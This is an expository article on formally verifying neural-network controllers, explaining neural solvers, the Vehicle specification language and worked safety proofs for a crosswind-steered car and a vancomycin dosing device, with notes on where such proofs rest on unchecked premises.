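# Deductive safety arguments for systems that steer by neural networks: from sensor readings to system-level safety

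## How a deductive safety argument about a neural network is built

A deductive safety argument is a mathematical proof that a system never does a particular unsafe thing, such as a car leaving its road or a medical device giving an overdose. Researchers have built such proofs for conventional control software for decades. The proofs are harder to build when part of the system is a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Such networks can learn complicated control strategies and still run fast enough to act in real time. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, mention uses ranging from cooling towers at CERN to advisory systems for pilots.

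One way around the difficulty is to split the proof into two parts. The first proves that the network, considered alone, has a certain property. The second proves that the whole system will avoid a particular unsafe behavior with any network that has this property. Repeating this for every unsafe behavior on a list shows that the system is safe, provided the list is complete.

### A network is a fixed function

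A trained neural network is a function that turns input numbers into output numbers through a fixed sequence of arithmetic. The arithmetic happens in units, which are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple non-linear rule to the sum. A very common rule is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

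Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, give an example small enough to work by hand. The inputs are 2 and 1. A unit with weights 1 and −1 computes 2 − 1 = 1. In the next layer, one unit multiplies this by −2 and outputs 0 because the result is negative, while a second unit multiplies it by 1 and outputs 1. The network's output is the first unit's value plus twice the second's, or 0 + 2 × 1 = 2.

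When both inputs lie between 1 and 2, this output can never fall to −1 or below. The output is a sum of two ReLU values with positive weights, and ReLU values are never negative, so the output is never below 0. This argument covers every input in the range. Testing cannot do the same, because the range contains infinitely many inputs and even a million successful tests would leave some unchecked.

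Even clever sampling cannot prove that a property holds, because the true range of outputs may be wider than the range the samples cover. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe an entrant named SobolBox that spreads test points over the inputs, searches from the promising ones for the highest and lowest outputs, and reports that a property holds if the outputs it has found stay clear of a violation. Its developer calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound".

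### How a neural solver works

A network with thousands of units is too large for the one-line argument above, so people use a program called a neural solver. The solver either proves that a property holds for all inputs in a stated range or returns an input that violates it.

A simple example is a network with one input x, between −1 and 1, and one ReLU unit, whose output is y = x − ReLU(2x). The property to prove is that y never exceeds 0. A quick method is to calculate the range of each term in turn. Since 2x lies between −2 and 2, ReLU(2x) lies between 0 and 2, so y must lie between −3 and 1. This bound is correct, but it doesn't prove the property because it allows positive values of y. The calculation treats x and ReLU(2x) as independent, although both depend on the same x.

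So the solver splits the problem at the point where ReLU bends, and looks for a violation on each side:

- If the unit is active, x is at least 0 and ReLU(2x) is simply 2x, so y = −x. A violation would need x ≥ 0 and −x > 0, which no number satisfies.
- If the unit is inactive, x is at most 0 and ReLU(2x) is 0, so y = x. A violation would need x ≤ 0 and x > 0, which is again impossible.

Every x falls under one case or the other, and the property holds for the whole range. Within each case, only linear constraints remain, which computers solve quickly.

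If the property is made slightly stricter, so that y must never exceed −0.01, the active case then has a solution, such as x = 0.005. The solver returns it as a counterexample that anyone can check by running the network. The violations fill 1% of the input range, so a hundred random tests would miss all of them about 37% of the time. With more inputs, the violating region can be a far smaller share of the input space.

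With many units the trouble is the number of cases. A network with N ReLU units has up to 2^N combinations of active and inactive, so even 300 units allow about 2 × 10^90. The problem is NP-complete, as Swisa and Katz (2025) recall in *Learning to Split*, which means that no known method escapes this kind of growth in the worst case. Solvers get by because they can often discard whole families of cases at once. Swisa and Katz show it on a network with two units, which receive 2x₁ and x₁ − x₂, where x₁ lies between −1 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 1. The output is minus the first ReLU value plus the second, and the solver asks whether it can fall to −0.5. Suppose that the unit receiving 2x₁ is inactive. Then x₁ is at most 0, so x₁ − x₂ cannot be positive, the other unit is inactive too, the output is 0, and the branch is finished. Had the solver started by supposing the other unit inactive, it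 would have learned only that x₁ is at most x₂, which leaves open whether the unit receiving 2x₁ is active. (The answer to the query is yes, incidentally: inputs of 0.3 and 0.7 give −0.6.)

Most modern solvers combine range calculation with case splitting, a method called branch-and-bound (*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, 2026). In the main track of the 2026 competition, the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems within the time limits, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The largest network in the benchmarks had 138 million parameters.

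These numbers make the method look slightly better for system safety than it is. In many of the image problems, the method only has to determine whether the network keeps its answer under tiny changes to one particular picture. Grese and Pasareanu note in *Verification of the learned model* that robustness proofs in general have the same limitation, since they cover only small regions around individual inputs. A safety argument usually needs a property that holds over every input the system can meet. Such a property is much easier to state and prove for a controller with five inputs than for a network that takes thousands of camera pixels.

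Solvers also make mistakes. Eight of the thirteen tools in the competition returned at least one wrong answer or claimed a violation without a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, and NeuralSAT, in fourth place, did so 94 times. Isac and colleagues name programming bugs and rounding as sources of error. They are working on a remedy in which the solver writes out a proof for a separate, simpler program to check. The proof records the tree of case splits and, at the end of each branch, the multipliers that combine the linear constraints into an obvious contradiction. Such proofs tend to be very large. The competition does not yet require them, but Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them as a longer-term goal.

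### From the network to the whole system

Proving a property of a neural network as a mathematical function does not by itself prove anything about the car it steers. Daggitt and colleagues write the complete system as W(S(N)), where N is the network, S is the conventional software around it, and W is the environment model. The software calls the network at fixed intervals and turns its output into driving actions. The environment model is a mathematical description of the sensors, the physics and whatever else surrounds the software.

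Two kinds of statement then need keeping apart. A system assertion, Φ (phi), is a precise statement that the whole system never does a particular unsafe thing, such as leaving the road. A network property, ψ (psi), relates the network's inputs to its outputs for every input in a stated range, and mentions neither roads nor wind. The argument has two parts:

ψ(N), and for every f: ψ(f) ⇒ Φ(W(S(f)))

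Here f is any function with the right kind of inputs and outputs. The right-hand part is the bridging proof, which holds for every f and therefore for N. The left-hand part gives ψ(N), so Φ(W(S(N))) follows.

The bridging proof doesn't refer to the actual network, so an engineer who retrains the network has to prove ψ again but can keep the bridging proof unchanged. However, someone must find a ψ that is strong enough for the bridging proof to work and weak enough for a real network to satisfy. They do this by working backwards from the system assertion to the property the network needs. Networks often fail to learn such a property from data alone, as Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025) point out in *Vehicle*, so developers may have to build it into the training as well.

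The two parts need different tools. A neural solver proves ψ(N); Daggitt and colleagues use one named Marabou. The bridging proof belongs in an interactive theorem prover, such as Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL or Imandra, where a person builds a proof and the software checks every step. Theorem provers handle distances, velocities and equations of motion well but networks poorly, while neural solvers have the opposite strengths. According to the 2025 paper, the largest network that anyone had verified wholly inside a theorem prover had a few hundred units.

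Vehicle is a language that connects the solver and the theorem prover. The user writes ψ once, and Vehicle translates it into queries for the solver and a statement that the theorem prover can use. Earlier work by Teuber and colleagues had proved both parts for a system of this kind but joined them with pen and paper, so a person had to make sure that both tools used the same ψ. Vehicle removes that weakness but adds a smaller one, because the theorem prover accepts ψ(N) as an axiom or an assumption without checking it. Anyone who relies on the conclusion must therefore trust both the solver and Vehicle. For Agda and Rocq, Vehicle also keeps a fingerprint of the network file that the solver examined, so it can detect whether someone has since replaced the file.

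Mismatched units are a mundane source of error. Networks learn best from inputs on a standard scale, so the software may convert a position between −4 and 4 metres into a number between 0 and 1 before the network receives it. If ψ is written in metres but the solver works with the converted numbers, the solver can prove a true statement about the wrong inputs. Daggitt and colleagues call the general problem the embedding gap. Their 2025 version of the schema includes a separate lemma for the conversion, between the proof about the network and the proof about the system.

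### One run and many runs

ψ is an open-loop property: it concerns a single run of the network, from input to output. Φ is a closed-loop property. It concerns the system as it operates, where each output moves the car and thereby changes what the sensors read next. A small error that is harmless in one run may add up over a thousand, and a large one may correct itself. An open-loop result settles neither question on its own.

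Some tools analyze the closed loop directly. They start from the set of states the system might be in, calculate a set that contains every state it could reach one step later, and repeat. The calculation is automatic but gets harder with every step, and Daggitt and colleagues report that such proofs rarely reach beyond a few hundred steps. If a car makes ten decisions a second, three hundred steps cover half a minute of driving.

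A bridging proof can cover all future time if it uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Suppose the condition is "the car is in this region of positions and speeds", and the region lies wholly on the road. If the car starts in the region and no step that begins there can end outside it, the car never leaves the road. ψ must guarantee that the network's output keeps the car in the region at each step. Solvers can sometimes also check that a step preserves the condition. One set of problems in the 2026 competition combines the controller and the equations of motion into a single network so that the solver can check this directly. The systems in those problems have between two and six state variables.

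### Steps that guarantee and steps that support

Engineers usually present the grounds for trusting a system as a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The steps of such an argument come in two kinds, which Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) distinguish in *Assurance 2.0*. In a deductive step the premises ensure the conclusion. In an inductive step they support it, perhaps strongly, without ensuring it. A million kilometres without an accident is inductive support for the claim that a car is safe. The two-part schema is deductive. (The word "inductive" is unlucky here, since proofs with invariants use mathematical induction, which is deductive.)

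A deductive argument guarantees its conclusion only if its premises are true. If W misdescribes the wind, the proof is still valid, but the car may leave the road. Deduction confines all doubt about the conclusion to the premises, where people can find and dispute it.

So far there has been one assertion, and safety involves many. Let Φ₁ to Φₙ be the assertion list, each with its own network property and its own bridging proof:

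for each i from 1 to n: ψᵢ(N), and for every f: ψᵢ(f) ⇒ Φᵢ(W(S(f)))

If all n proofs concern the same N, S and W, the system satisfies every assertion on the list. It does not yet follow that the system is safe. A car that provably stays on its road and under the speed limit can still hit a pedestrian. To get from the list to safety the argument needs one more premise, the completeness premise:

if Φ₁ to Φₙ all hold of a system, that system is safe.

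Bloomfield and Rushby point out that an argument step that goes through a list of hazards or components is deductive only with evidence that the list is complete and that the overall claim breaks up into claims about the items. Without that evidence the step is inductive, however rigorous the n proofs beneath it are. A neural solver or theorem prover cannot supply the evidence from the proofs alone, because all n proofs would still check if someone had forgotten a hazard. The evidence has to come from people who study the system and its use, through methods such as hazard analysis.

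### Questions for any such argument

An argument of this form can fail in its premises even when every proof in it is correct, so the premises are what a reader should examine in a particular case:

- How far can a sensor reading, or a network's estimate based on it, lie from the truth? A stated limit of this kind is a perception error bound, and it matters a great deal whether somebody proved it, measured it or simply assumed it.
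- Which physics, weather and behaviour of other agents does the environment model allow, and does the real setting stay within that?
- For which inputs did the solver prove ψ, and can the running system ever produce an input outside that range?
- Does the code on the device compute the same function as the N in the proof? Many solvers reason about exact real numbers, while computers round.
- Who drew up the assertion list, and what evidence is there that nothing is missing from it?

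## A car in a crosswind: a complete proof from sensor error to staying on the road

A neural network steers a car along a straight road, 6 units wide, in a changing crosswind. Its position sensor is always slightly off. Daggitt and colleagues proved that the car never leaves the road. The system is small enough that the whole argument, from sensor error to staying on the road, fits in a few lines of algebra.

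The problem is older than neural controllers. *The use of a formal simulator to verify a simple real time control program* (Boyer, Green and Moore, 1990) describes a mechanically produced proof that a conventional program keeps a vehicle within three units of its intended course. The documentation of Imandra, one of the theorem provers that Vehicle supports, works through that program using whole numbers and no sensor error. The neural version allows fractional positions and sensor error, and replaces the program with a neural network.

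### The model and the two properties

The model moves in steps, and every position and speed in it is a sideways one, with zero at the centre line. At step t the wind speed is wₜ, the car's position is pₜ, its own sideways speed is vₜ and the sensor reads sₜ. In the next step the wind shifts by dₜ₊₁ and the sensor errs by eₜ₊₁, which gives four updates:

- wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + dₜ₊₁ (the wind changes)
- pₜ₊₁ = pₜ + vₜ + wₜ₊₁ (the car moves by its own speed plus the wind's)
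- sₜ₊₁ = pₜ₊₁ + eₜ₊₁ (the sensor reads the new position, with an error)
- vₜ₊₁ = vₜ + N(sₜ₊₁, sₜ) (the network changes the car's speed)

The network receives only the current and previous sensor readings, so it has no direct information about the wind. Each wind shift lies between −1 and 1, and each sensor error between −0.25 and 0.25. All four quantities start at zero, as Daggitt and colleagues specify in their first paper on Vehicle, from 2022. The system assertion Φ is that the position lies between −3 and 3 after any number of steps, for all wind shifts and sensor errors within those limits.

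The network property ψ is:

for all x and y between −3.25 and 3.25: |N(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25

Here x is the current reading and y the previous one. The network's output must stay within 1.25 of y − 2x, which is a sensible way to steer. The expression y − 2x equals −(x − y) − x, where x − y is the distance the car seems to have drifted in the last step and x is its apparent distance from the centre line. The first term cancels the drift, and the second sends the car back by x.

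### The proof

Write the network's output as the formula plus a deviation δ (delta):

N(sₜ₊₁, sₜ) = sₜ − 2sₜ₊₁ + δ

As long as both readings lie in the range that ψ covers, δ is smaller than 1.25 in size. The update for position, applied one step later, gives:

pₜ₊₂ = pₜ₊₁ + vₜ₊₁ + wₜ₊₂

Now replace vₜ₊₁ and wₜ₊₂ using their own updates:

pₜ₊₂ = pₜ₊₁ + (vₜ + wₜ₊₁) + N(sₜ₊₁, sₜ) + dₜ₊₂

The bracket is the distance the car moved in the step before, which is pₜ₊₁ − pₜ. Therefore:

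pₜ₊₂ = 2pₜ₊₁ − pₜ + N(sₜ₊₁, sₜ) + dₜ₊₂

Each reading is a position plus an error, so the network's output is (pₜ + eₜ) − 2(pₜ₊₁ + eₜ₊₁) + δ. Put this in, and the old positions cancel:

pₜ₊₂ = dₜ₊₂ − 2eₜ₊₁ + eₜ + δ

The car's next position depends only on the latest wind shift, two sensor errors and the network's deviation. The wind shift contributes at most 1, the sensor errors at most 0.5 and 0.25, and the deviation less than 1.25, so the car will be less than 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 1.25 = 3 from the centre and still on the road.

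This step relied on ψ, which covers only readings up to 3.25. The limit is 3.25 because a car on the road is at most 3 from the centre and the sensor adds at most 0.25. If the car is on the road at steps t and t + 1, both readings are therefore in range, so ψ applies and the car is on the road at step t + 2. The reasoning is not circular, because it uses the car's position at earlier steps to prove that the car is on the road at a later one.

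The argument still needs a starting point. At step 0 the car is at the centre. At step 1 its own speed is still zero, so only the wind moves it, by at most 1. The car is on the road at both steps, so it is also on the road at step 2, then at step 3, and at every later step. Daggitt and colleagues state the theorem in Agda for every list of allowed wind shifts and sensor errors, and prove it by induction over the list.

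The same algebra yields an invariant for a single moment: the car is on the road, the last reading is within 0.25 of the true position, and p + v + w is less than 2 in absolute value. The Imandra proof of the 1990 program uses a very similar condition, a list of thirteen "good" combinations of the position p and the combined speed v + w. In all thirteen, p + v + w lies between −2 and 2.

### The sum as an error budget

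The four terms work like a budget, with half the width of the road as the amount available.

| Source of error | Times counted | Cost at sensor error 0.25 | Cost at sensor error 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind shift, up to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Current sensor error | 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Previous sensor error | 1 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Network deviation, under 1.25 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Total | | 3 | 3.45 |

A sensor error of 0.25 uses up the whole budget, and the car can actually come that close to the edge. Suppose the wind shifts by +1 in each of the first three steps, the network deviates by +1.2 each time, and the sensor reads 0.25 too high at step 1 and 0.25 too low at step 2. The car's positions are then 1, 1.7 and 2.95.

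With a sensor error of 0.4, the total is 3.45 and the proof fails. A failed proof doesn't show that a car is unsafe, since a better proof might exist, but none exists here because the car can leave the road. If the sensor reads 0.4 too high and then 0.4 too low in the same three steps, the car's positions are 1, 1.4 and 3.4, and the last is off the road. This happens even though the network satisfies ψ throughout and all the readings lie between 0 and 1.4, well inside the range of ψ.

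An engineer can repair the proof for the worse sensor by tightening ψ. The network's deviation must then stay below 0.8 instead of 1.25, for readings up to 3.4 instead of 3.25, and the solver has to check the network against this stricter property. In general, the sum of the wind limit, the deviation limit and three times the sensor limit must not exceed half the road's width. Even a network that computed y − 2x exactly would keep the car on the road only for sensor errors up to two thirds of a unit.

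Daggitt and colleagues admitted in 2022 that the problem is hardly challenging for a network, and that theirs, with over 20,000 nodes, is "complete overkill". A single unit with weights −2 and 1 and no ReLU would satisfy ψ perfectly. A more realistic controller would also have to pass through waypoints or avoid parts of the road. The allowed deviation of 1.25 leaves room for these goals as well as for imperfect training, because the bridging proof holds as long as the controller stays within 1.25 of the formula.

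However, ψ is too weak to prove the second theorem of 1990, which says that the vehicle returns to its course whenever the wind holds steady for at least four steps. In a steady wind, the equation above guarantees only that the neural car stays within 2 units of the centre. A network with a constant deviation of 1.2 could keep the car 1.2 units off centre forever.

Φ is also a weaker guarantee than "the car stays on the road" might suggest, because the model treats the car as a point. If the edge is 3 units from the centre of the road, the wheels of a car 2 units wide cross it when the car's centre is only 2 units out. The 3 in the theorem therefore has to be half the road's width minus half the car's width.

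The model also puts no limit on the wind speed or the car's sideways speed. Letting the wind grow makes the theorem stronger, but the proof is easier because the car's speed can grow to match. After a hundred wind shifts of +1, the car has to move against the wind at about 100 units per step to stay where it is, which no real car can do. Vehicle's *Exporting to Agda*, a tutorial on the example, uses metres and metres per second, and the equations add speeds directly to positions, so each step must last one second. A controller that ran ten times a second would need different equations, and quite possibly a different ψ.

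### The embedding gap

So far N has taken its readings in metres, but in the 2025 version of the example the software first adds 4 to each reading and divides by 8. If N′ is the network as it stands in its file, then:

N(x, y) = N′((x + 4)/8, (y + 4)/8)

The solver works on N′. Call its inputs a and b. The range from −3.25 to 3.25 becomes 0.09375 to 0.90625, and ψ turns into a property ψ′:

for all a and b between 0.09375 and 0.90625: |N′(a, b) + 16a − 8b − 4| < 1.25

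That line is hard to recognise as a rule about steering, so it is easy to get wrong. Suppose an engineer forgets the rescaling and asks the solver to prove |N′(a, b) + 2a − b| < 1.25 for a and b between −3.25 and 3.25. A network that computes b − 2a passes. In the car, however, the network receives rescaled readings, so its output is (y − 2x − 4)/8. With the car at the centre, no wind and a perfect sensor, that output is −0.5 when it should be 0. The solver's proof is correct, but the car drifts, and at the fifth step it is 3.6 units from the centre and off the road.

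To close this embedding gap, Daggitt and colleagues divide the whole proof into three lemmas:

- for every f: ψ(f) ⇒ Φ(W(S(f))), which is the bridging proof, in metres;
- for every g: ψ′(g) ⇒ ψ(g with rescaled inputs), which connects the network's numbers to metres;
- ψ′(N′), which the solver proves for the actual network.

For the car, the rescaling lemma is a single substitution, 8a − 4 for x and 8b − 4 for y. In general, the lemma is awkward to prove with either kind of tool. Neural solvers cannot analyze the conversion code, and in a theorem prover a person would have to write out ψ′ by hand for a network that may have tens of thousands of inputs.

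### One specification for training, solver and theorem prover

The Vehicle specification for the car consists of ψ and the rescaling function, both in metres. It is about twenty lines long, and someone who knows about steering but not about neural networks can read and check it. Vehicle's compiler translates it for training, for the solver and for the theorem prover.

For training, it turns ψ into a loss function, a number that measures how badly the network violates the property. If N(x, y) + 2x − y is 1.6 at some pair of readings, a simple loss there would be 0.35, the excess over 1.25. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. This makes the network more likely to satisfy ψ but doesn't guarantee it, and Daggitt and colleagues describe finding a training method that does as an open problem. They used this kind of training for the network in a later medical example, but not for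 the car's network.

Vehicle turns the search for a violation of ψ′ into two queries for the solver, Marabou, because the network's output can be too low or too high. One query looks for inputs where N′(a, b) + 16a − 8b is 2.75 or less, and the other for inputs where it is 5.25 or more. If Marabou finds such inputs, Vehicle converts them back into metres so the engineer can inspect the pair of sensor readings. In the 2022 version, where the network took metres directly, Daggitt and colleagues report that Marabou ruled out both violations in about 20 seconds on a mid-range laptop.

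They chose Marabou because ψ relates the output to the inputs, and many faster solvers could only bound the output independently of the inputs. Such a bound would be of little use here, because the correct output runs from −9.75 to 9.75 over the full set of readings, and a network could stay within that range while steering the wrong way.

Vehicle writes a file for the theorem prover that declares the network as a function without a definition and states that the function satisfies ψ. Daggitt and colleagues proved the crosswind theorem in all four supported provers: Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. Connecting Vehicle to each prover took fewer than 1,000 lines of compiler code, compared with more than 60,000 for the connections to training tools and solvers.

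The argument now also depends on the compiler preserving the meaning of ψ in its translations. The 2025 paper reports soundness proofs, checked in Agda, for the translations to the loss function and to the solver's queries, but has none for the translation to theorem provers. The 2026 paper gives a pen-and-paper proof that one stage of that translation is sound, assuming that several other parts of the compiler work correctly.

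### What the theorem prover takes on trust

All four provers accept ψ unchecked, but in slightly different forms:

- In Agda, a command in the generated file asks Vehicle for the stored verdict, and Vehicle checks the network file's fingerprint before it answers.
- In Rocq and Imandra, ψ is an axiom about a function whose inner workings are hidden.
- In Isabelle/HOL, ψ is an assumption of a "locale", a named context whose theorems hold on condition that its assumptions do.

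An advantage of the Isabelle form is that the condition is explicit in the theorem: the car stays on the road if its controller satisfies ψ. If solvers begin to produce proofs that Isabelle can check, a user could remove the condition without changing anything else.

An axiom that introduces a contradiction makes a proof worthless, because every statement then follows. The axiom about the car doesn't introduce one, since at least one function, y − 2x, satisfies ψ. But the network in the car might not satisfy ψ. Every step in the theorem prover would still be correct, but the theorem would not apply to the car's actual controller.

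A bug in the solver or the translation could cause this. The Rocq file that Daggitt and colleagues print with their 2026 paper seems to contain a translation bug. It rescales each reading x to x + 4/8, where the Agda file has (x + 4)/8. The Rocq version therefore just adds a half to each reading, so its axiom is not what Marabou checked. The mistake may be only in the printed version, and a pair of brackets would fix it. But Rocq could not have caught it, because it has no other statement of ψ to compare the axiom with.

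People can also break the link by how they handle the files. According to the 2022 paper, somebody could alter the statement of ψ in the generated Agda file without Vehicle detecting it. An older edition of Vehicle's manual, *Exporting a specification to an ITP*, states that Agda ran its check only when it first read the file or when the file's contents changed, so it could miss a new network mid-session. If a user exports the specification without a stored solver result, Vehicle turns every property into a bare postulate. To learn whether a solver ever examined the network, a reviewer has to check how the file justifies ψ, because the theorem about the car reads the same either way.

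## A drug-dosing device: one proved assertion and the hazards outside it

The crosswind car's proof needs only algebra because the car moves in discrete steps, but the amount of a drug in the blood changes continuously between doses, so a proof about it also needs calculus. Daggitt and colleagues built such a proof in Rocq for a device that doses patients with the antibiotic vancomycin. To their knowledge, it was the first in a general-purpose theorem prover for a continuous system with a neural controller. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, gives the medical background and more of the proof. The theorem is about too much vancomycin, which can damage the kidneys, and does not cover too little, which may leave the infection untreated.

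### The network and the model of the body

The network has five inputs, two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, and one output, the size of the next dose. The solver's check covers these ranges:

- drug concentration in the blood, from zero to the safe limit
- body temperature, from 36.5 to 40 °C
- white blood cell count, from 7,500 to 20,000 per microlitre
- age, from 18 to 89
- weight, from 50 to 100 kg

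Sirman and colleagues simulated 50 patients for 24 days, with a hand-written rule choosing a dose every 12 hours, and trained a network on the resulting data to imitate the rule.

The environment model treats the body as a single container of volume V. A swallowed dose D passes into the blood at a rate set by an absorption constant kₐ and leaves it at a rate set by an elimination constant kₑ. At time t after the dose, it contributes this much to the concentration:

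C(D, t) = D × kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) × (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

The curve rises while the drug is absorbed faster than it is cleared, peaks at time τ = ln(kₐ/kₑ) / (kₐ − kₑ), and then falls towards zero. The model's total concentration is the sum of the curves for all doses so far. This sum is exact within the model, because clearance is proportional to concentration and so the effects of separate doses add. Both papers call it an over-estimate, on the grounds that the body clears a drug faster when there is more of it, but this mistake doesn't invalidate the proof.

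### The assertion and the property

The system assertion Φ is that the total concentration never exceeds a safe limit L, at any time and after any number of doses. The network property ψ is a rule about a single dose:

for every input in the ranges above: c + k × N(c, temperature, white cells, age, weight) ≤ L

Here c is the present concentration and k = C(1, τ) is the peak concentration that one unit of drug produces. So the present concentration plus the new dose's peak must stay within the limit.

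The formula for k contains exponentials, which Marabou cannot handle, but for one patient they are fixed numbers, so ψ is linear in the dose. The user supplies fractions slightly above and below each exponential. Vehicle uses whichever gives the higher estimate of the peak, and Rocq proves that the true values lie between the fractions.

### The induction over doses

Suppose the device is about to give a dose and the total concentration is c, which is at most L. If every earlier dose has passed its peak, the drug from those doses can only decline, so it contributes at most c from then on. The new dose contributes at most its own peak. By ψ, the two together are at most L, so the patient is safe until the next dose, when the same argument applies. By induction from the first dose, the patient is safe through any number of doses. The Rocq proof is about 1,200 lines long, and many of them deal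 with derivatives and continuity.

The argument depends on spacing the doses at least τ apart. A dose that has not yet peaked is still entering the blood, so a low reading is a poor guide to how high the concentration will go. With L = 30, V = 10, kₐ = 4.5 and kₑ = 3.5, τ is about 0.25. A first dose of 720 satisfies ψ and would peak at 29.9. At time 0.1 the concentration is 21.7, and ψ allows another dose of 199. By time 0.25 the total concentration is about 37, so the patient has had an overdose even though the network satisfied ψ both times.

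The theorem allows a patient to begin with some drug in the blood, and the network takes this into account when it chooses the first dose, but the sum of curves includes only the doses the device gives. Adding a term for the earlier drug would close this small gap, and the induction would still work as long as the body had finished absorbing that drug.

### One dose, and two constants in the wrong order

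The numbers above come from the file that Vehicle generated for Rocq, which also sets the interval between doses to 2. With these values, k is about 0.0415. If the concentration is 20, it may rise by at most 10, so a dose of 240 passes the solver's check and a dose of 241 fails.

Daggitt and colleagues print a solver command that swaps the constants, setting kₐ = 3.5 and kₑ = 4.5. This doesn't change τ, but it lowers k to about 0.0323. A network checked with the swapped constants could give almost 930 units to a patient with no drug in the blood. If the patient's true constants were those in the file, the concentration would peak at 38.6.

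A mixture would be worse still. With the command's constants and the file's fractions for the exponentials, the calculated peak is negative, and every dose passes however large it is. Vehicle doesn't check the fractions, but here the theorem prover offers real protection, since Rocq could not prove that the fractions fit the constants. The fractions in the file do fit the file's own order. Vehicle also stores the parameters along with the solver's result and exports from that store, so the printed command is probably just a slip. (The prose of Sirman and colleagues also reverses the two cases when it explains the signs. Their specification has them right.)

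The values look like placeholders. If the unit of time is an hour, the blood loses half its drug about every 12 minutes, and a dose of 720 falls to about 0.26 by the next dose two hours later. The induction is meant to rule out dangerous build-up from one dose to the next, but with these values the drug hardly builds up. The bridging proof also holds for slower elimination, because it requires only positive constants, kₐ different from kₑ, and sufficient spacing. But the solver's result holds only for the numbers it received, so a patient with different constants needs a new check.

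### A network that gives nothing

If the network always outputs a dose of zero, the concentration never rises, so ψ holds and the overdose theorem follows. The specification's only other property of the network is that doses are never negative, which zero also satisfies. The device is then provably safe in the sense of Φ, but the patient's infection goes untreated.

The check that Marabou ran differs slightly. Because Marabou has trouble with strict inequalities, Sirman and colleagues changed the second property to require doses above zero. This version rules out a network that always outputs exactly zero but still allows one that always outputs 0.0005. Near the limit, the revised ψ requires outputs below 0.001, which they count as zero. The device's software must also treat these outputs as zero and give no dose, because at the limit even a tiny dose would violate the assertion.

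None of this means that their network undertreats anyone, though the proof would hold even if the network were useless. They trained it to imitate a sensible rule but say they have not evaluated it, because its purpose was to show that a network could meet the specification.

The missing assertion is that once treatment is under way, the drug concentration never drops below some effective level. Proving it would require a second network property, one that guarantees a minimum dose instead of a maximum. The cautious assumptions would also reverse, because the patient most at risk of falling below the minimum concentration is one who clears the drug quickly, while the patient most at risk of exceeding the maximum clears it slowly.

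Adding an assertion for the floor would also have exposed the placeholder values. With doses two hours apart and a ceiling of 30, the concentration just before each later dose is at most about 0.26, whatever the network does, so no controller could satisfy both assertions unless the floor were almost zero. Adding assertions can therefore reveal a problem in the environment model that a single assertion would miss.

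### What the overdose proof takes as given

In the car model, the sensor has an error of up to 0.25. Here the theorem assumes that the network receives the exact concentration, so the perception error bound is zero. Allowing for error would not be difficult. If readings could be up to 2 units too low, ψ would have to keep the reading plus the new peak below 28, and the device would have to give no drug at readings above 28. Someone would still have to establish the bound of 2 for a real instrument.

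The proof also assumes that the patient's constants stay fixed throughout treatment, which matters just as much. Suppose the kidneys begin to clear the drug half as fast, so kₑ falls from 3.5 to 1.75. A dose of 720, which the original check allows for a patient with no drug in the blood, now produces a peak of 39.5. This is a likely way for the assumption to fail, because vancomycin can itself injure the kidneys. Sirman and colleagues cite a clinical study that reported such injury in 31.7% of patients.

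Volume raises a similar problem. In the simulation it depends on age and weight, but ψ uses one fixed value for everyone from 50 to 100 kg, because a volume that varied with the inputs would make the property non-linear. A user can enter the right volume for a particular patient, but the proof cannot establish that it is right.

A patient's readings can also leave the ranges that the solver covered. A temperature of 40.5 °C is outside them, and so is a white cell count of 6,000, which is normal for a healthy adult. The proof may therefore no longer apply to a patient who recovers. Readings never leave these ranges in the training simulation, because it clips temperature and cell count at fixed limits.

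Finally, the model describes oral doses and a body with one compartment. nlmixr2's *Alqahtani 2018 vancomycin* documents a model, fitted to 28 heart-surgery patients, that has intravenous doses, two compartments, and clearance that varies with kidney function. *Impact of model-informed precision dosing in adults receiving vancomycin via continuous infusion* (Deschepper, 2026) reports on a trial in which the drug was infused continuously, so an induction over separate doses doesn't apply to that treatment.

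### Assertions with a floor and a ceiling

Insulin dosing needs a two-sided assertion, because too little insulin lets blood glucose climb and too much can bring on a coma or death. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) pairs a neural insulin controller with a simple backup that sets insulin to zero, since a pump cannot take insulin back. That makes sense as a brief response to falling glucose, but a person with type 1 diabetes cannot survive long-term without insulin.

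*Automated Synthesis of Safe Digital Controllers for Sampled-Data Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (2019) requires a conventional insulin controller to keep glucose between 4 and 16 mmol/L for 24 hours. It reports the probability that glucose stays in this range, with a confidence interval.

Singh, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Glycemic Safety Tube*, aim for a safety guarantee that holds at all times. Their controller is a set of formulas, with no neural network. Their model tracks glucose, insulin in the blood, and the delayed action of that insulin. They prove on paper that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL for every patient within stated ranges and every meal up to a stated strength, provided that six inequalities hold. When glucose reaches 180, the available insulin action must outweigh the effect of the strongest meal. When it falls to 70, the pump is already off, so the body's own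 recovery must outweigh the effect of the insulin still acting.

The theorem's conditions are demanding. With the paper's average patient values, the floor inequality limits the error in insulin action to less than 0.004 per minute. A second inequality then limits changes in the controller's target for that action to 0.0001 per minute, each minute. A meal that adds 4 mg/dL of glucose per minute calls for a controller whose target can reach 0.022 per minute, and reaching that level from zero would take over three and a half hours. Ordinary meals therefore seem unlikely to satisfy all six inequalities.

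The perception error bound is also weaker than the proof requires. The controller estimates insulin levels from glucose readings, and Singh and colleagues treat three standard deviations of estimation error as an absolute limit. Even if the errors follow a normal distribution, about one in 370 will exceed that limit.

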